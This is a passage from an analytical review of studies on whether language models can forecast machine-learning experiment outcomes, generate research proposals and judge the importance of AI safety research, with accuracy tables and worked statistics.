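Leakage from training data is a bigger concern here. Mule and colleagues divided ideas at random between training and testing within each period, so the model learned from ideas of the same age as those in the test. Qwen3 also has no published training cut-off date. Mule and colleagues argue that the model is unlikely to be relying on memorized answers, because they removed results from the descriptions and the model did so badly before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning might have trained it to use partly memorized information, such as which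 methods later became popular.

They also tested the models on 705 pairs from other fields, using papers from 2024 onwards. The fine-tuned model that had reached 77.1% scored only 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. On 52 pairs from 2025 alone, the same fine-tuned model got 53.9%, the best fine-tuned version got 57.7% and GPT-5 got 48.1%. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from leakage, because the new pairs also covered unfamiliar subjects and included pairs with close results, which the main test left out. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best of the small models reached 67.5%.

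The newer idea won in about 55% of the main test pairs and the older one in 21%, while in the rest both ideas came from the same year. Always picking the newer idea, and guessing at random when both were from the same year, would get about 67% right, more than GPT-5. The fine-tuned model does better than this rule, but its accuracy falls from 77.1% to 65.4% on same-year pairs. The lower figure is more relevant to the safety team, since all the ideas on its list are new.

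### Experiments with no published results

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their own experiments for *Language Models as AI Research World Models* instead of using published results. They collected 2,653 records from nine research environments, using almost 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Each environment has a fixed starting system, experimental set-up and metric. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to predict how much a specific change to the code or settings would improve the score.

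Wang and colleagues tested whether results from one environment help forecast outcomes in another where nobody has recorded any. They used five environments for training small language models. For each one, Claude predicted the effects of 71 changes, first without any records and then with 244 records from the other four. They removed those 71 changes and their near-duplicates from the records so that Claude could not copy the answers.

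They compared the predicted and actual rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.63 without records and 0.73 with them. If the data are roughly normal, these averages correspond to picking the better of two changes about 72% and 77% of the time. The correlation was higher with records in all five environments, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement excluded zero in only three.

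A simple method that copied the results of the most similar past changes had an average correlation of only 0.36. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a procedure for updating a network's weights. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the simple method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the starting system already used Muon, and the change made the score worse by 0.036. Claude, without seeing any records, had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

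Wang and colleagues then had each method choose 3 changes out of 16 and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16. The average shortfall was 0.0111 bits per byte for random choices, 0.0025 for Claude without records and 0.0012 for Claude with records from other environments. Most of the improvement over random choices therefore came from what Claude already knew. The further improvement from the records is only about a quarter of the typical variation between repeated runs of the same system, so a team might not notice it.

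This is encouraging for a team entering a new area, especially because forecasting is cheap. Scoring 16 changes cost about $6, while a typical experiment cost about $127. But the five environments were closely related and all used the same metric, so good transfer between them is only weak evidence that records from training small models would help forecast a study of how models recognise safety tests.

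Newer models have also done fairly well without records. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight small machine-learning competitions. Five models then predicted the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and actual changes, and 82% of the time it correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.62 and got the direction right 76% of the time.

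Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Astra's forecasts explained 81% of the variation in outcomes on one task and 2% on another. The safety team therefore couldn't assume that a model's average accuracy would apply to the team's own work. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the apparent forecasting errors may come from noise in the results.

They conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. For example, when a score improved by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also show this pattern, because it keeps uncertain forecasts close to the average. A team choosing between ideas needs to know how much improvement to expect after a given forecast. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averages about 0.8,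 so the team should shrink the forecasts slightly.

### What a given accuracy is worth

An accuracy of 60% sounds barely better than guessing, but it can be quite useful for choosing from a long list. Suppose the true values of ideas and the model's forecasts are jointly normal with correlation r. For two ideas picked at random, the difference in forecasts and the difference in true values also have correlation r. The model picks the better idea when these differences have the same sign, which gives a pairwise accuracy of

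p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the team picks the idea with the highest forecast out of n, it gains an average of r × eₙ standard deviations over a random pick. Here eₙ is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.25 for 50.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
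| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.69 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.25 |

At 60% pairwise accuracy, the team gets almost a third of the gain from perfect forecasts. The fine-tuned system that got 64% on the harder pairs would give about 43%. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, the fifty noisy estimates had a pairwise accuracy of about 65%, and the team still gained 5 units over the average direction.

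Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured the gain in practice. An AI agent that writes and tests solutions to machine-learning tasks wrote 15 candidates at each step instead of one. A language model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the average score after 24 hours rose from 0.684 to 0.711. With this method, the agent reached 0.684 after about 15 hours.

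Testing all 15 candidates at each step and keeping the best would have given 0.748, ignoring the resources the extra tests would use. The forecasts therefore captured about two-fifths of the possible gain. That run used a fairly small open model. In a separate test on pairs of candidates, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the better one about 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy on such pairs rose to 78.5% when a model could run five-minute pilot experiments before choosing.

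The figures in the table depend on the normal distribution, but the value of research may be much less evenly spread. Suppose one idea out of 100 is worth far more than all the others combined. A model that ranks the other 99 perfectly but puts this one last gets 98% of pairs right, yet a team that trusts its ranking never finds the most valuable idea.

The table also assumes that the test pairs are typical of the ideas on the team's list. Pairs with a large gap between them are easier. With a correlation of 0.31, a model gets 60% of random pairs right, but its accuracy depends on the gap in true value:

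| Gap in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 75% |

Mule and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by about 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations. They left out pairs less than 0.8 standard deviations apart, which would be about 43% of random pairs if the scores were normally distributed. With their mix of gaps, an accuracy of 77.1% implies a correlation of about 0.59, not the 0.75 in the table. The same model would get about 70% of random pairs right, and the gain from choosing the best of ten would be 0.90 standard deviations instead of 1.15. Foster and colleagues also discarded near-ties, to keep random noise from deciding the winner, so their accuracies are probably a little higher than they would be on random pairs.

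The rule about showing pairs in both orders has the opposite effect, because it can make a model's score lower than the accuracy a team could get by using the model. Suppose a model is right on 65% of pairs, wrong on 25%, and changes its answer with the order on the other 10%. Its strict score is 65%, but a team that tossed a coin for the inconsistent pairs would be right on 70% on average.

A team's own list may also be harder for a model than the test, because a team would normally throw out the ideas it expects to fail before consulting a model. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to worsen the score, to get a wide range of outcomes. If the outcomes of the remaining ideas on a team's list varied half as much and the model's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.70 to about 0.44, and pairwise accuracy from 75% to about 65%.

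### Comparing ideas with different goals

In all of these tests, people chose the goal and the metric before the model made its forecast. The two ideas in a pair always had the same goal, but the safety team has to choose between projects with different goals. A forecast could be right about which of two classifiers will flag more of the prompts that a model treats as tests, but it wouldn't tell the team whether to build a classifier or study the saved copies instead.

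The tests also didn't measure how well models forecast which results will change decisions. A benchmark score is usually available soon after an experiment ends. Whether a company delays a release because of a safety study depends on the people involved, their deadlines and what else they have learned by then, so a model that forecasts scores well could be much worse at forecasting decisions.

Even for a single idea, the forecast depends on the metric. Mule and colleagues describe a sound-classification method that came first on one benchmark and ranked much lower on another. Their model correctly favoured the method on the first benchmark and its rivals on the second. A team deciding whether to develop the method would still have had to judge which benchmark was closer to its needs.

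## How good the research directions proposed by models are

A forecast can only help with a research direction that somebody has already written down. If the safety team also wants a model to propose directions, it needs to know how many of the proposals are worth considering. This is hard to measure, because a proposal can seem promising and still fail when somebody tries it.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

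Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers who work on language models to write one idea each for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics. A language model then put all the ideas into the same style, so that the writing would not reveal the author. Expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the system's ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ideas 4.8.

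The human researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and how novel (0.73) an idea seemed, but almost not at all with its feasibility, so an unworkable idea could still score well.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. The model had proposed 24 of the ideas and people had proposed 19. The researchers had up to three months and could change details of the experiments but not the method. New reviewers scored the finished papers and code, again without knowing which ideas were the model's.

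| Average score out of 10 | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The model's ideas lost significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores, and their advantage disappeared. They ended up scoring lower, but with only 43 ideas this could be chance. Some of the fall was probably due to slightly lucky initial reviews, because the model's 24 ideas had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while its ideas in the full 2024 study averaged about 5.5. This luck explains at most about 0.5 of the 1.9 points they lost.

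Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so these results are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. They are better evidence about how well experts can judge ideas in advance. Experts' scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated, and the model's ideas that were rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward. A model's proposals are therefore best judged after somebody has carried them out.

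### Running every proposal

Kanke tested six models in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model received seven recent papers about language models, one at a time, with their code. For each paper, it could choose its own questions and had to propose five small experiments that would show whether a direction deserved more investment. Each model worked once as a single agent and once as a team of four copies, in which two made proposals, one criticised them and one chose the final five.

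For each experiment, the agent set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability of passing it. It also ranked the five experiments. Another agent then tried to carry out every experiment without seeing the forecasts or the ranking. It had one A100 chip for at most 45 minutes. Only 3 of the 415 experiments failed to produce a result.

Three models then judged whether each experiment was sound, meaning that it followed its plan and produced valid evidence, and rated its research value. Two models searched the literature for close prior work, and an experiment counted as new if neither found any. In a later review, three models judged whether each experiment went beyond the source paper and whether most researchers would have thought of it.

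| Experiments | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 415 | 100% |
| Sound, valuable and new | 194 | 47% |
| Sound, valuable, new, beyond the source paper and not obvious | 73 | 18% |

The source papers were at most about two months old, so "new" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet. About 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction that the paper had only suggested. Kanke also had each model list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposals matched an item on these lists. One paper described a faster way for a language model to generate text and argued that the method was correct. The four larger models all began their proposals for this paper with the same check of that argument, both alone and as teams.

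Even so, the models differed greatly. Of the 140 proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 84 went beyond the paper and were not obvious, compared with 17 of the 135 from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two OpenAI models also made 17 of the 19 proposals that opened a new direction. But the reviewing models recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments, so less obvious experiments were not always more promising.

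Working as a team did not clearly help. Out of five experiments, teams averaged 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new than single agents did, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.52. Each set of five cost $24 with a team and $15 with a single agent.

Those costs cover proposing and running the experiments but not judging them. All 415 cost about $1,600, or about $22 for each of the 73 in the last row of the table. A team that could reliably recognise proposals like those 73 could afford to generate thousands and run the best.

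It is less certain that the 73 are good, because models made all the judgements. Two of the three judges also proposed and carried out experiments in the study, and there were no human proposals for comparison. When Kanke had another model insert one error into each of ten experiments, the judges caught eight of the errors and raised no false alarms on the originals, which suggests that they can recognise unsound work. The evidence on novelty is weaker, because one of the two models that searched the literature found close prior work for 28 of the experiments and the other found it for 117.

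In a much larger experiment, AI agents also did careful work on fairly ordinary questions. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents that wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. People from 35 laboratories gave them topics and budgets. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, 2026). They scored the agents' studies higher than the human papers for experimental rigour (9.0 out of 10 to 7.0), but slightly lower for novelty (7.1 to 7.5) and significance (7.0 to 7.3). The agents often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests.

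### What the agents expected and preferred

Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Kanke compared each agent's forecasts with those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the source paper and the five experimental plans.

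| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The pass rate on the other six papers, used for every experiment | 0.240 |
| A fresh copy of the proposing model | 0.198 |
| The agent that proposed the experiments | 0.192 |
| Average forecast of fresh copies of all six models | 0.179 |

The agent had searched the literature and could read the paper's code, but this gave it no measurable advantage over its fresh copy. This is encouraging for using a predictor to forecast research, because the fresh copy was in much the same position as a predictor. However, every plan had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, so the agent may have written most of what it had learned into the plan.

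Predicting that an experiment will pass its threshold is different from predicting that it will be useful. For example, four sets of proposals included a test of whether a model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. The reviewing models thought all four results supported the claim that they do more damage, but only three of the tests passed. Those three had required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth had required 8. Across the study, half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

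The agents were worse at choosing among their own proposals than at forecasting the results. The experiment an agent ranked first was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with an expected 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, with a success rate only 3 percentage points lower (confidence interval for the difference: −8 to 15). The experiment it ranked first was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

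Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first, then rank their experiments in roughly the order they had written them. The first experiment matched a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, and the fifth 35%. The fresh copies also favoured whatever came first. Their top choices were non-obvious extensions of the paper less often than random picks would have been.

A scaffold could reduce part of this bias by shuffling the proposals before asking for a ranking, but shuffling would not remove a preference for obvious experiments. The judges shared that preference, so the 38% figure may overstate how good the agents' choices were.

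### Proposals written from the 2025 literature

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a whole research area to work from, rather than a single paper to follow up. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, such as code generation. They then compared the proposals with papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026.

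One score measures how much the proposals and the 2026 papers cite the same earlier work. The other compares their ideas. A model summarises each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model checks whether any similar proposal agrees with a given paper on each part.

Unusual agreements count for more. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper on that part. In research on machine learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach, so an agreement on the problem has a weight of 1.8 and an agreement on the approach has a weight of 4.6.

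Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another, which gives the human level. The models reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is low because most papers have little in common. It averages about 12% on ideas, so the models' actual score on ideas was about 2%.

The human papers had more chances to match. Most sets contained 300 proposals, while each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers. For two models, Zhong and colleagues generated as many proposals as there were papers. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the small sets don't explain most of the gap.

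Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding the problems people work on than at turning them into concrete approaches, but their detailed figures only partly support this. Averaged over the four areas, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached about 9% of the human level on problems and 5% on approaches, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached about 26% on problems and 33% on approaches. People also agree with one another much less often on approaches than on problems, so a low raw score on approaches is not a weakness specific to models.

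Eleven reviewers then assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half the proposals shared an idea with one of the 2026 papers in the sample, and the other half matched no paper.

| Average score out of 100 | 2026 papers | Proposals that match a paper | Proposals that match none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
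| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |

The reviewers thought the proposals were written almost as well as the papers but were much less likely to succeed. They identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated and wrongly said the same of 39% of the papers, so some reviewers may have marked proposals down for sounding like AI. The comparison also favored the papers because researchers had already tried those ideas and could drop the ones that failed.

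*IdeaTaste* probably understates what the best models can now propose, because none of the six models it tested was among the strongest available in late 2026. The six included Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model of its generation, but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which made most of the less obvious proposals in Kanke's study.

### Whether matching later papers measures originality

A perfect match with later papers would show only that a model can propose the research a field was going to do anyway. A model would score zero for proposing something valuable that nobody thought of in 2026.

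The human level also partly measures how similar people's work is. If a popular model comes out in January and fifty groups test it by August, their papers will match one another closely, but models limited to the literature of 2025 will have no information about it. Two papers by the same group will also often match.

Even a proposal that addresses the same problem as a paper can fail to match it without being worse. Some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Loading the right ones from memory takes time. A 2026 paper dealt with this by training the router, the part of the model that picks the experts, to reuse recent ones. One AI proposal suggested almost the same method and counted as a match. Another suggested predicting which experts the model would need and loading them early. It did not match, but the score does not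 show that it was worse.

The clearest reason to doubt that the idea score is a good measure of research taste is that it ranked the model with the worst proposals first. When the models had no assigned topic, Llama 4 Scout had an idea score of 3.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.2%. Yet reviewers gave Llama's proposals an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100 and DeepSeek's 46.9, nearly as high as the human papers. There were only 16 proposals from each model.

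Zhong and colleagues reply that reviewers should have liked the unmatched proposals if these were overlooked opportunities, but the reviewers expected them to succeed less often than the matched ones. This is a reasonable answer for the typical unmatched proposal, and it suggests that the models are unlikely to have had many excellent ideas that people missed. It is weaker evidence about the best few, since an average over 48 proposals could hide two or three good ones. The reviewers also had to guess whether untested ideas would work, and Si and colleagues found that such guesses are often wrong.

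Checking a model's proposals against later papers is therefore a fair test of whether it can anticipate a field. To find out whether it can contribute something the field lacks, which this check tests poorly, someone would have to carry out a sample of the proposals that matched no later paper.

### Many agents on the same project

A model's proposals also tend to repeat one another. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, with instructions not to repeat earlier ones. Only about 200 per topic were distinct. If one distinct idea in 1,000 is good, 200 distinct ideas have an 18% chance of including a good one, compared with 98% for 4,000.

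Agents also crowd onto the same projects when many of them choose independently. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports an experiment by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents built on leading models each chose their own AI safety project. Their choices were as crowded as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. When the agents used a weighted random draw, that number rose to about 890.

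To make the draw, an agent divides its field into 5 to 10 options and weights each by how much promising work it contains. It picks one with a random number generator, then repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single project. Agents that listed the options and took their favourite did not clearly spread out across different projects, so most of the improvement came from the random numbers.

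The figure of 890 can be larger than the number of agents because it describes how often two agents coincide. If each agent picks at random from 60 equally likely projects, two agents have a 1 in 60 chance of choosing the same one. The expected number of different projects that somebody works on is then:

| Number of agents | Picking from 60 projects | Picking from 890 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 52 | 112 |
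| 1,000 | 60 | 601 |

The draw sometimes assigns an agent a project it considers worse than its favourite, and Fantl says that Averroes Labs could not measure how much value this loses. If a second agent on the same project adds nothing, the 120 agents do better with the draw as long as the projects they draw are worth, on average, at least 46% as much as their favourites. That seems likely if the weights are sensible. But repeating a study can help check its result, so the true threshold is probably higher.

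*IdeaTaste* similarly found that, with no assigned topic, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research covered 36 different tasks, while the same number of human papers covered 200. When the scaffold gave each agent a topic and let later agents see earlier proposals, the proposals covered 192 tasks. A scaffold can therefore diversify proposals fairly easily, but this barely increased the number of human ideas the model matched.

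Crowding would also be a problem with a predictor. It gives the same answer to the same query, so teams with the same aim and the same list of projects would all get the same top project. The predictor could take announced plans into account, but not the plans of other teams consulting it at the same time. To spread teams across projects, a scaffold could choose a project at random, weighted by the predictor's estimates. This matters more for a laboratory running thousands of agents than for a single small team.

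### Whether generating or ranking is weaker

If the safety team has one system generate proposals and another rank them, ranking looks like the weaker step for small experiments that follow from existing work. In Kanke's study, nearly half of all the proposals were worth running, and the agents' first choices were no more likely to be worth running than random picks.

Which model generated the proposals made a much bigger difference than having a model choose among them. Of the proposals from the two larger Claude models, 13% went beyond the paper and were not obvious, compared with 60% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Taking an agent's own first choice left its share about the same, and letting a fresh copy of the agent choose lowered it. A team that wants less obvious experiments should therefore currently spend more effort on choosing the generator than on having models rank its proposals.

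Models still forecast results fairly well, and choosing by forecast helped the agents that Foster and colleagues tested. Those agents chose among candidates with the same goal and metric, whereas the models in Kanke's study had to judge which experiments were most worth pursuing without a metric, and they ranked them directly. A scaffold that calculated the ranking from forecasts and how much the team values each possible result might do better, but Kanke's study did not include one.

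Generating ideas is a more serious limit if the team wants a new direction. Only about one experiment in twenty opened a new direction, and the models started from a paper that people had written and Kanke had selected. Each experiment costs about $4 to propose and run, so the team could make up for a low rate by generating more. It would then depend on the ranking to find the new directions, and current models tend to favour more obvious experiments.

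Generating more proposals also doesn't help with directions that a model never proposes. A model given a paper on how AI models recognise safety tests might well suggest a natural follow-up, such as running the tests on saved copies from earlier in training. But if nobody had yet noticed that models recognise tests, the team would have no such paper to give it.

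## Whether models can judge importance when no outcome is available

Suppose somebody on the safety team notices, without any help, that models recognise when they are being tested, and the team wants to know whether this is important enough to spend a year on. Much of the value of AI safety research comes from its effect on systems that don't exist yet. The team would like to know now whether a study will make a difference to a model in 2032, but nobody can score an answer yet.

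### Where a question about value has a checkable answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. Each has an example in the safety team's work:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a metric improved | Raising the share of test prompts that the classifier flags |
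| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out when in training a model learns to spot tests |
| Conceptual research | They mostly have to think about it | Working out whether behavioural tests could ever certify much more capable systems |

Alignment research can aim to improve a numerical score. For example, Anthropic scored its automated alignment researchers by how much of the gap they closed between a model's starting score on a safety benchmark and a perfect score.

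Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science, because experiments and formal methods correct them. He places a lot of alignment research in this category. He thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in philosophy and futurism, where they lack these checks.

This classification is about finished work, though, and people may only be able to assess the value of a normal-science study conceptually. For example, the team can check whether a model's ability to recognize tests appears late in training, but the value of knowing this depends on how developers will train and test future models and on what those models might do.

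If a study is meant to inform a decision nine months away, the team can soon check whether the result was clear and whether it changed the decision. The benefit of that change is harder to check, because if the company withholds a model because of the study, nobody sees what harm the model would have done. If the decision is in 2032, until then the team can check only whether the result was clear.

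Some of the most important benefits of research are improbable. Suppose one predictor gives a study a 2% chance of preventing a serious accident and another gives it 1%. Even if the team could observe every prevented accident, it would need to follow roughly a thousand similar studies to tell reliably which predictor was right.

### Do models prefer the same proposals as safety researchers?

When no outcomes are available, researchers have compared models' judgements with people's. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety in *TASTE*. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which funds four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 used each proposal to write questions that might have motivated it. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well in tests but new attacks still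 get through in use.

Baig and colleagues discarded the weaker questions, added some of their own, and ended up with 45. The same model, run inside a scaffold, then wrote new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering reduced these to three per question, or 135 in total.

They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. The scorers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A score of 5 meant a proposal was comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher, and 1 meant it was like a typical language model's output. The scores therefore reflect both how well a proposal was worked out and how important its problem was.

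Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when the first researcher reported strong confidence.

The discussions didn't raise agreement in general: experienced safety researchers agreed in 49% of all comparisons afterwards. They agreed in 68% of the comparisons where they felt strongly confident, but those were only 65 of the 353. In the rest they agreed about 44% of the time, no more often than chance.

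Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart. The two proposals in a pair could come from different questions, and no proposal appeared in more than ten pairs. For the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

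They then tested 19 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. Most models were close to chance. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 unrelated pairs, the best would also score about 60% on average, so the top score alone is little evidence of skill.

There is better evidence that Fable 5 has some ability to judge importance. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which would be very unlikely by chance.

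If the two figures are comparable, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. In these pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The models and the researchers had been told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' written reasons relied mainly on the question in 42% of these cases, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

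This is a useful warning for the safety team, because a study can answer a question directly and still be the less valuable one if the question misses part of the original worry.

### How much the researchers' agreement shows

The results can support either side. Models are worse than people at predicting what safety researchers prefer, which is a reason for people to keep choosing the research. But people agree only moderately with each other, even on pairs selected for being clear.

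A simple model helps to interpret the agreement rates. Suppose each pair has one proposal that researchers in general tend to prefer, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

| Agreement between two researchers | How often each picks the generally preferred proposal |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

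Under this model, a system that always chose the generally preferred proposal would match only about 87% of the benchmark's answers, because the rest would reflect one researcher's disagreement with the general view. A team that relied on a single researcher's first impression would choose that proposal only 62% of the time, so averaging several people's scores would help.

Sharing experts' preferences would not help a model choose research if researchers in general preferred the wrong proposal. Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for an idea were a poor predictor of how the finished work would score. Nobody carried out the proposals in Baig and colleagues' study, so their benchmark can test whether a model shares experts' preferences but not whether those preferences are right.

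The discussions also show why researchers disagreed. A language model sorted the transcripts, so the figures are approximate:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Someone misread the proposal, or its text was confusing | 23% |
| It was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Someone did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
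| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

This is some evidence about the optimistic claim that people with the same aim disagree mainly about forecasts. A good predictor could help with about a third of the disagreements, those that came from differing expectations or overlooked work. It would help little with the 21% that came from different weights, unless the team first agreed on its aim.

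The benchmark has few pairs and few raters, with only four raters per proposal. A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that capturing the range of human opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item, as reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*.

The tests also predate the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic in November still described another newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "poorly calibrated" about novelty and the relative importance of technical details. That assessment came from biology exercises, so it is only indirect evidence about safety research.

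Showing models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models in the benchmark, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A predictor trained on reviews of proposals could similarly learn reviewers' tastes and predict their judgments well without learning anything about importance.

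### Choosing what a project should do next

Another test is whether models would continue a project as its authors would. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, built 80 pairs of research directions from 19 recent machine-learning papers. In each pair, one direction came from a paper's own suggestions for future work and the other from a similar paper. They gave models the first paper's goal and main results.

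One project trained an AI agent to answer questions by searching biomedical papers. The researchers sensibly suggested giving the agent tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations. The alternative, also sensible, was to let human experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions.

Trehan and Chopra showed each pair in both orders to eight models. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. Random guessing would produce each of these two results in 25% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the models' choice changed with the order.

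Ten people also judged 23 of the pairs, seeing each in only one order. They picked the authors' direction in 58 of 95 choices, or 61%. The models' results imply that the models would have picked it 55% to 76% of the time if they had seen each pair once in a random order. This suggests that models may match people at this task, but Trehan and Chopra avoid a direct comparison, and the people and models did not judge the same set of pairs. The people had a median of three years' experience in machine learning, and most had no degree beyond a bachelor's.

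A crude rule, always choosing the direction closer in meaning to the project description, would have beaten every model. By a standard measure of text similarity, the authors' direction was the closer one in 64 of the 80 pairs, so the rule would be right 80% of the time. A model could therefore score well on this test by recognising which direction belongs with the paper, without judging which is more valuable.

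The direction a paper's authors suggest is not necessarily better than the alternatives. Authors may suggest future work that they can easily do, or that they would like somebody else to do. Trehan and Chopra accept that some of the alternatives could be better, so they report agreement with authors instead of accuracy.

The disagreements are more informative, because models shared many of them. At least four of the eight models consistently chose the alternative in 24 pairs. If each model had disagreed with the authors independently, at its actual rate, this would have happened in only about ten pairs. Some of the authors' suggestions may have been weak, but the models may also have common preferences. For example, when the authors had suggested applying a method in practice, the most common choice among models that disagreed was to test whether it worked at larger scale or in more settings.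 If models do share preferences, taking a vote among several of them would not remove the bias.

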